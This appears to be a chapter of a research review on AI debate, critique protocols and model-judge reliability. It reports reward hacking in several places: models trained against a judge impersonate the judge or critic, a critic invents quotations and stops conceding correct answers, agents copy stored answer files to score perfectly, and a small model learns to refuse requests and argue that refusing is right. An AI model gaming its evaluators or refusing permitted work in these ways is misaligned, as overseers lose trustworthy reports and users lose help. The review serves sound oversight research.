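The first experiments seemed to contradict one another. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got better results with questions from the same collection by letting the debaters, but not the judge, read the story. Two people argued for different answers and could quote short passages, which the judge knew to be genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where one person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the story. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues, working mostly on tasks with no hidden text, found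 that debate didn't consistently do better than having the judge answer alone.

The hidden text explains much of the difference. Judges in the 2023 experiment started with almost no idea of the answer, and the debaters showed them 3.5% of the story on average. If one debater misdescribed a scene, the other could quote it, giving the judge evidence she couldn't get any other way. A judge who can already see everything benefits only if the debate helps her understand or check it.

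A 50-page proof falls between these cases. The adjudicator has every page but no time to read them all, so a critic who sends her to page 31 gives her evidence she would otherwise have missed. She must then decide whether the lemma on that page is false, and experiments with hidden stories are a poor guide to how well she will do that.

### People reading debates between models

An experiment from October 2026 had no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people took part in several versions of the experiment, and each saw only one debate or consultancy. They began by choosing between two statements on a scientific or technical subject. One pair concerned American policy in the 1970s: either the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, or it paid for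 research into such flights and concluded that they weren't viable. (The ban is the true one.)

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended the two statements for three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn, and the participant chose again. In the consultancy version, a single copy defended one statement, which could be true or false, and the participant could ask the model questions. Participants weren't experts and were told not to look anything up.

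| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The debates corrected almost five people for each one they misled. The lone consultant misled slightly more people than it corrected, and it raised people's confidence more than the debates did. A reader who asks a model to explain its own answer is in much the same position as the people who heard only the consultant.

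The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is still a poor score when chance is 50%. If an adjudicator is right 57.6% of the time about both true and false claims, her ruling multiplies the odds in favor of the side she picks by only 1.36. The debate group also had more room to improve, since it started ten points lower. People who began with a mistaken general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, improved from 20% right to 44%, which is still below chance.

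Letting adjudicators decline to rule helps. Among people who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An evaluator could count low-confidence rulings as unresolved. But consultancy also made people confident without making them more accurate, so she should measure how well confidence predicts accuracy under the conditions in which she will use it.

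The judge's own ability also matters. In the 2023 experiment, the better half of the judges were each right in at least 90% of debates between people. Some of that was probably luck, because each judge saw so few debates, but the result is a good reason to test candidates before choosing a judge.

### Models as judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues also had models judge the debates. The table covers six of these judges, without the artificial beliefs that the researchers added in other versions.

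| Judge | Right before the debate | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, are statistically clear. Gemma answered most questions correctly before it was given both sides' arguments, but did no better than chance afterward.

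Five of the six still ended up far more accurate than the people, because their training data had probably included the facts, which left little for a debate to add. For the same reason, the test is a poor guide to disputes over a new proof, where the judge can't have memorized the answer.

### Juries

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes afterwards, so the members never met. The majority was right in 31 groups before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised the post-debate number to 47 (65.3%), the best result of any method they tried with people.

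Weighted voting therefore beat ordinary voting by two groups out of 72, which could easily be luck. The benefit of having three people instead of one is also uncertain. If three independent judges are each right 61% of the time, their majority will be right about 66% of the time, but 72 groups are too few to show whether the majorities here did that well.

Discussing the question in groups after reading the debate didn't make people more accurate. Before the discussion, 63.0% of group members were right, and afterward 62.2% were.

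Discussion could make models less accurate judges. The researchers formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, told some copies to start from a true general belief and others from a false one, and had them discuss each debate. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When consensus was not required, a copy that was outvoted but right switched to the majority's answer 25.8% of the time, while one that was outvoted but wrong switched 17.7% of the time.

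Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. The judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference to either kind of panel. An evaluator with several adjudicators should have them rule separately and count the votes, because this takes less work than a discussion and makes a confident mistake less likely to spread.

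### When a critic is worth listening to

Model judges can gain much more from a critic on tasks where they can check what it says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which involve working out a rule from examples and applying it to a grid. A strong model proposed an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the answer, then decided whether the answer was right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer and there was no critic.

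They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong answers so that a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
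| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, accepted a wrong answer in 18.3% of cases after consultancy and 8.3% after debate.

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It did nothing in the other two, where the critic gpt-oss-120B was slightly worse at this than its judge and the critic Qwen3.5-35B was less than one point better. The gains can't be explained by checking being easier than solving, because that was true for the critics in all five pairings.

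A further test fits this explanation. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model that was already acting as debater and critic. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge scored higher than the old one without a critic, while scores after a debate hardly changed.

The gain from debate also depends on the judge's prompt. The original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. With that prompt, the 35B judge rejected many correct answers in consultancy, where it saw only one side. A simpler prompt improved its consultancy results and halved the gain from debate to 7.3 points, which is probably the fairer estimate for this pairing.

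Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. But an evaluator can easily check the condition on her own task. She can take a sample of answers she knows to be right or wrong and compare the critic's accuracy on them with the judge's accuracy before it receives the critic's output. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge, it will probably help little.

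Human adjudicators will often meet this condition, since the critics may know far more than they do. But an adjudicator must also be able to follow the objection, which gets harder as the knowledge gap widens. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate may work best when the gap is neither very small nor very large. A good witness helps because checking it takes much less skill than finding it.

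### Checking an objection or taking the critic's word

A judge can verify an objection by running the test, redoing the calculation or reading the passage. It can instead defer, treating the objection as testimony and deciding whom to believe. A judge that prefers the proposer's reply without checking anything is also deferring.

One of the programming problems is to find a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number, s. The lowest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected s as too low only if it was below n. Judging alone, Qwen3.5-35B traced the sample inputs, marked them as passed in a table and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge worked it out for itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3, which should be impossible because three nodes give a total of at least 5. The program accepted these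 values, so the judge rejected the program.

In another case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic named this input, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table that included a special rule for zero, which the program didn't have, and dismissed the objection with 99% confidence. The critic's input was enough to show that the program was wrong, and the judge needed to follow only three lines of code to check it.

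Elasky and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus, read a sample of verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. They counted only correct verdicts:

| Judge | Checked after consultancy | Checked after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing from debate checked less when a critic was present, as if the critic had already done the checking. No person reviewed Claude's readings, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but Claude would have had to apply its standards very unevenly to produce a drop from 82% to 31% by mistake.

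Deferring to critics is riskier when they make false accusations. On the puzzles, only 3 of about 61 objections were to correct answers. On the programming problems, the share was 15% for Qwen3.5-122B, 17% for gpt-oss-120B and 33% for Qwen3.5-35B (calculated from the published rates). A common mistake was to trace through the code, miss a line and report a bug that wasn't there. Some objections to wrong answers may have named the wrong fault, and a critique protocol would reject those too.

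Suppose a third of a critic's objections are false. If the adjudicator upholds them all, a third of the errors she records will not be real. If she checks each one and rules correctly on 90% of the true objections and 90% of the false ones, that share falls to about 5%.

Even a written-out check can describe a flaw that doesn't exist. In one debate, both sides correctly said a program was right, but the judge overruled them, citing a bug that would occur when a certain variable equalled −1. The line just above the supposed bug ruled out that case. For code, the judge can guard against this by running the program on the critic's input. For other claims, the judge can at least copy out the exact line being ruled on, which makes it harder to reject a program or proof for something it doesn't contain.

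The critics' later speeches made almost no difference to the verdict. In 94% to 99% of cases in the three successful pairings, judges who read only the opening objection reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate. A single objection and a careful check would therefore often work as well as a long exchange and cost much less. A reply from the answerer may still be worth having where critics often make things up.

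### Why people side with the model

People also defer to models, which can be hard to notice because deferring to a good model gets good results. Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) reported that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. This looked like evidence that people can spot a model's mistakes. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the conversations and suggests a simpler explanation for the results on factual questions: people gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise trusted the model.

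Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, which gives her 55% on average. A model gets 70% right, both on the questions she knows and on the others. If she answers what she knows and copies the model on everything else, she scores 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 82%. This is higher than either would score alone, even though she detects none of the model's errors on questions she couldn't already answer. On a test where she knows none of the answers, the same strategy gives her 70%, the same as the model alone.

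The transcripts fit this account. Conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one, and people did best when they didn't question the model at all. This isn't proof, because harder questions probably produce longer conversations anyway. The pattern didn't appear in questions about a long story that people didn't have time to read, whose answers few of them could have known.

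Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult two-option questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone got 75% right, while people with its help got 69%. Those who also read the model's arguments for both answers got 73%, which isn't reliably different from the model's score.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers considered 48 questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation into Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

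GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. People with the list of questions were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so both groups would have done just as well by accepting every answer without research. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when GPT-4 was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts who reviewed the lists for the wrong answers thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

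This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A critic's objection partly counteracts it, because the adjudicator no longer has to find the contradiction herself. But objections can also bias her. After upholding ten in a row, she may expect the eleventh to be right. It is therefore safer not to tell her which model made the claim or how often it has been right before.

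How an argument is presented can also matter. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026) that manipulative styles of argument shifted people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

### Ruling on a single step

In almost all of these experiments, judges ruled on a whole answer, deciding which statement was true or whether a program worked. An adjudicator in a critique protocol rules on the objection alone, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of how well she will do. Elasky and colleagues' judges came closest to ruling on an objection, but even they could ignore it and reject the answer for a reason of their own.

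An older experiment by the research organization Ought (2020) did test single steps. It studied factored evaluation, which splits a judgment among people who each see only a small part. The experimenters wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step, without seeing the review or the rest of the argument.

People couldn't tell true claims from false ones without seeing an argument. When they judged the steps of arguments one or two levels deep, their combined judgments beat chance, because false claims tended to need at least one implausible step. Critique protocols rely on this principle, which worked to some extent. However, participants judged individual steps inconsistently, with some rejecting steps that others found plausible.

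Inconsistent rulings cause many sound arguments to fail when rejecting any one step is enough to reject the whole argument. If each person wrongly rejects a sound step 10% of the time, an argument with seven sound steps has a 52% chance of failing. A protocol in which the critic challenges a single step needs only one ruling, so random mistakes don't build up this way. But a critic that can predict which sound steps people tend to reject will challenge those.

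Missing context is one reason a small claim can be hard to judge. Suppose one step in an argument is that a reviewer enjoyed a film, and the evidence is that she wrote "I have never laughed so much". That is good evidence if the film is a comedy and bad evidence if it is a tragedy. If the genre isn't given, two sensible people could easily rule differently because they assume different genres.

The same thing can happen in mathematics. Suppose page 31 of a proof contains the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime, and the critic replies "n = 40". The expression is not prime at n = 40, so an adjudicator who sees only page 31 will uphold the objection. But if n is defined on page 4 as a whole number from 0 to 39 throughout the proof, the claim is true and her ruling is wrong, even though it was correct given what she saw.

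She therefore needs to see the disputed step and the definitions and assumptions it relies on. If the critic alone chooses the supporting passages, it can leave out page 4. The simplest safeguard is to let the answerer add passages and let the adjudicator search the full answer, though this makes each ruling slower. If she needs half the proof to understand one line, the claim wasn't local, and she should leave it unresolved.

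### How to test an adjudicator

Since accuracy varies so much between people, models and tasks, an evaluator should test her adjudicator on claims whose outcomes she already knows. The procedure is the same for a person and a model:

1. Collect about 50 valid objections from the kind of task the adjudicator will face. Good sources are programs that fail a test, and proofs in which someone later found an error.
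2. Collect about 50 false accusations. The best are false objections that critics have really made, such as a bug report based on a misread line of code. Include some that are wrong only because of a definition elsewhere in the answer, and some that name the wrong fault in an answer that really is wrong.
3. Mix them, and don't reveal the proportions. Give the adjudicator exactly what she will have in real use: the same excerpts, replies, tools and time limit, and the option of leaving a claim unresolved.
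4. For each ruling, ask for her confidence and for the line, calculation or test result that decided it. Check some of these. A judge that gives correct rulings for invented reasons is probably deferring.
5. Work out separately how often she upholds valid objections and how often she upholds false ones. Overall accuracy can hide an adjudicator who upholds everything.
6. Show her some of the same claims again later, in a different order and different wording. If her rulings change, use several adjudicators and count their votes.
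7. Look for a pattern in her mistakes, then write more false claims of that kind and test her on them. A dishonest critic would look for the same weakness.

As with any judge's verdict, how far to trust a ruling depends on the starting rate (here, the share of all objections that are valid) as well as the two rates in step 5. Suppose an adjudicator upholds 90% of valid objections and 10% of false ones. If half of all objections are valid, 90% of the objections she upholds will be valid, but that share drops to 69% if only a fifth of all objections are valid.

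A test of this size gives rough estimates. If the adjudicator upholds 5 of the 50 false accusations, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. At half an hour per ruling, as in the mathematics trial, 100 claims take a person 50 hours. An evaluator with less time can start with ten claims of each kind, which is enough to rule out an adjudicator who upholds everything or is guessing. The evaluator should repeat the test with fresh examples when the critics change, because new critics may make kinds of false accusations that the old ones did not.

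## What happens when models are trained to win the judge's verdict

A judge's error rates depend partly on the answers it reads. Most of the tests so far used answers that no developer had optimized to win that judge's approval. But many developers also use a judge's verdicts as the reward in training, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

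Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The wrong answers it accepts probably share a feature, such as a confident tone. They earn as much reward as accepted right answers, so training makes them more common. The judge may soon accept 80% of the model's wrong answers, even though the judge hasn't changed. This is called reward hacking. The model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring, while its performance on the real task stays the same or gets worse.

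### How training finds a judge's errors

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this with Qwen3-4B, a small model that answered school arithmetic problems and judged its own answers. Zhou had it answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy near 20%. After two rounds of training on its own verdicts, the share of its answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at 20%. It accepted about 96% of right answers throughout, while the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. The ratio of these rates, s/α, fell from 1.48 to 1.07, and the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 28% to about 21%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate didn't inflate.

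During training, a model may learn to exploit a lesser error of the judge before its worst one. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied worthless answers that some judges accept, such as strings of empty symbols. For each kind, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. A kind that makes up 1% of the model's answers and is accepted 90% of the time would earn a reward in 9 of every 1,000 answers, while one that makes up 4% and is accepted 40% of the time would earn a reward in 16. In all 12 main runs with reward hacking, the kind with the highest product took hold first. The kind that the judge accepted most often was first in only six of those runs.

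Lyu and colleagues had planted these answers in the model beforehand because they were otherwise too rare for training to reinforce. The result still shows that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether it can be hacked. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was hacked in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was hacked in only one.

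Researchers can track a judge's decline with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). As before, θ is the share of answers that are right, and s and α are the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. If v is the share of all answers that it accepts, then

$$\text{MCC}=(s-\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{\theta\,(1-\theta)}{v\,(1-v)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If 700 of 1,000 answers are right, a judge that accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.53. If it starts accepting 80% of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls only from 81% to 69%, but its MCC falls to 0.14. The MCC is the same correlation, r, that limits how far a judge can reduce the number of true labels needed. The reduction is at most 28% when the MCC is 0.53 and less than 2% when it is 0.14.

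### Adding a critic to the training

A critic might stop this by pointing out errors that the judge would miss. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge was frozen, meaning that training never changed it, and could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, after which a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

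They compared three versions:

- **Solo:** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
- **Critique:** Bob reads the solution and criticizes it before the judge decides.
- **Rebuttal:** Alice replies to Bob's critique before the judge decides.

The same model plays both Alice and Bob, and each can reason privately before writing. The judge votes eight times. If six votes are for Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice for matching them.

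| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
| True answers | 77.3% | Held roughly steady |

Training on true answers beat training with the judge alone by 4.67 percentage points before rounding. Adding a critic gained 2.11 points, or 45% of that gap. The 45% figure is rough because it rests on three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and only one with true answers.

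The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and needs a method that still works if she trains for too long. In the solo runs, Alice's reward kept rising after the peak while her accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

When Alice trained without a critic, the judge rewarded her for impersonating it or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such text. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, solely because the solutions it read had changed. When Alice trained with a critic, she didn't develop these habits, though she still took mathematical shortcuts.

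Slower training could explain some of the difference. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the solo learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A solo run at that pace might also have taken longer to go wrong. But accuracy with a critic levelled off about 40% of the way through, when both players had largely stopped improving, and stayed there, so slower training probably isn't the whole explanation.

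Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critique version was then less accurate, but adding a rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge with a critic. A rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge in early trials. This suggests that extra turns are worth adding mainly when the judge can't solve the problem alone.

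### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured long critiques, and Bob came to win almost every exchange. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so she has nothing to learn from. Bob also has a built-in advantage because he can tailor his critique to her solution, while she has to prepare for any critique.

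The limit didn't make Bob honest. Against the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution and used capital letters for emphasis. In most runs he was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because his reward was higher when the judge ruled against Alice. Marro and colleagues' protocol has a similar weakness.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this because they discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first response. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. That may be good enough for training Alice, but an evaluator who needs a critic to find real errors can't use Bob as is.

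The limit can also make the judge miss a subtle flaw that Bob has found. A witness such as "n = 40" fits easily into 100 words, but Bob may not have room to explain an error that depends on three definitions and a skipped case.

The judge's task was also harder because it had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, rather than rule on a claim about one step. A solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer, so even after Bob had exposed a real flaw, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. Asking the judge only whether Bob's objection holds would avoid this, but Alice would then lose for slips that don't affect her answer.

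Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could see that the unlimited game was failing. On a task without known answers, a developer would see Bob winning almost every exchange but couldn't easily tell whether he deserved to.

### Why similar experiments disagree

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers.

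A model's accuracy can rise while its judge gets worse. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 700 of 1,000 answers are right, its verdicts are correct 42.5% of the time and its MCC is 0.19. But a right answer still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training continues to favour right answers. Such a judge can still be useful for training, but its acceptance rate would be a very poor estimate of the model's accuracy.

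The two experiments agree more than their main results suggest. Kenton and colleagues' critic also exploited the judge until they limited the length of its responses. Wells and colleagues' critic could write several hundred words and always spoke last. The tasks also differed, in that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team had to restrict the model's reasoning. When a model has little left to learn about the problems, persuading the judge may be the easier way to gain reward.

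Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment found that optimizing the critic added little. They imitated the pressure of training without training any models. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, then calculated what would happen if each side picked its most successful option from a small sample. This cost about $500 per question, so the main results cover only 28 questions.

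On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but picking the best critiques made almost no further difference on average. Rebuttals helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on Lean proofs.

One programming problem shows how a better critique can help the judge even when it contains an error. A walker starts at the centre of a three-point line and steps at random until it has visited both ends. The program's formula gave an average of 6 steps, but the right answer is 5, since the walker needs one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. One critic also calculated 6 and found no counterexample, while another calculated 4 and objected. The second critic's arithmetic was wrong, but the input it named did expose the faulty program. The judge gave the program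 no chance of being correct after this critique, and a 59% chance after the first.

Training can develop a trick over thousands of steps and apply it across questions, whereas selecting from a sample of answers can't produce behaviour the model almost never shows. Kenton and colleagues found that persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, probably because a judge tends to have the same weaknesses across problems. A fixed critic may therefore be enough against light optimization but fail against prolonged training. In their early trials, critics that didn't train alongside Alice did no better than having no critic, or did worse. Neither result is strong enough to settle how much the critic's own training matters.

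Other protocols may have their own problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models to play a prover–estimator game. They designed the rewards to match the theory but still report misaligned incentives.

### Systems that contain their own judge

A judge can lose its value even if nobody trains on its verdicts. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) studied 75 search systems from a 2024 competition. A model judge called UMBRELA had graded how relevant each passage was to a query, and they used those grades to re-sort every system's results. Any competitor could have done the same with that judge.

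Human assessments showed that the re-sorted results were better. But when UMBRELA also did the grading, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, while they scored only 0.68 to 0.72 under the human assessments. Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs that UMBRELA and people ranked in opposite orders rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top five, they disagreed on about seven of the ten pairs. People had judged results for only 27 queries, so the order of the top five is uncertain, but the small number of queries can't easily explain the inflated scores.

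Dietz calls the wider pattern a co-adaptation spiral in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*. Researchers confirm that a judge's ratings of existing systems agree with people's. Developers then build similar judges into new systems, often with real benefits. Even if nobody cheats, the new systems produce output that the judge scores highly, so the earlier test no longer shows how well the judge grades them. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from one search method, which would give that method a perfect score.

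Leaked grading materials can have the same effect. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a report-writing system the judge's prompts and the list of facts the judge would check for. The system then scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure. When the researchers compared one of its reports with an ordinary one on the same topic, they couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts.

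Dietz argues that developers can build any automated safeguard, such as a panel of judges, into their own systems, but can't do the same with human judgment. This is only partly true, because developers also train models to predict human ratings. But a system can't incorporate judgments that people make after it is finished, which supports Dietz's recommendation to collect new human labels in every round of evaluation.

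### Grading a model after such training

An evaluator who plans to grade a model should not let its developer use her judge to supply rewards, select training data or choose between drafts, and she should keep the judge's prompts secret.

That separation isn't enough, because judges share errors. When Zhou trained a model to satisfy three judges from different families, a fourth judge not used in the training went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that learned to refuse requests and argue that refusing was correct. GPT-4.1, which was also not used as a judge in the training, preferred the small model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark.

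The evaluator therefore also needs true labels that she has kept out of training, and she should use them to re-test the judge on the new model's own answers. Old answers won't reveal the judge's errors that the model has just learned to exploit. Even a small test can detect a large change. If the judge used to accept 12 of 30 wrong answers and now accepts 24 of 30, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. She should choose the test answers from across the whole task. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on 15 directories agreed with people 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

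During training, the developer should plot the judge's acceptance rate beside the accuracy measured with true labels. If acceptance rises and accuracy doesn't, the model is probably learning to exploit the judge's errors. The acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, which is 10 percentage points for a model that is right 90% of the time and 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time. Hard problems therefore leave the most room for reward hacking, and true labels for them are also the hardest to get.

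Some warning signs can be spotted without labels, such as solutions that address the judge, assessments that keep getting shorter, a critic that wins almost every exchange, or a sudden perfect score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents found stored result files, copied the expected answers and scored 100% on tests where honest runs scored between 35% and 89%. Even if none of these signs appear, the model may be exploiting the judge in a less obvious way.

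A judge can also be made harder to fool by having it write down its own answer before it assesses the model's. In Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer, and about 1% when it had to write its answer down first. But that judge could solve 93% of the problems. On harder programming tasks, the smallest judge did worse when it had to write its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that the judge can compare directly, so it offers little help with a 50-page proof that the judge couldn't have written.
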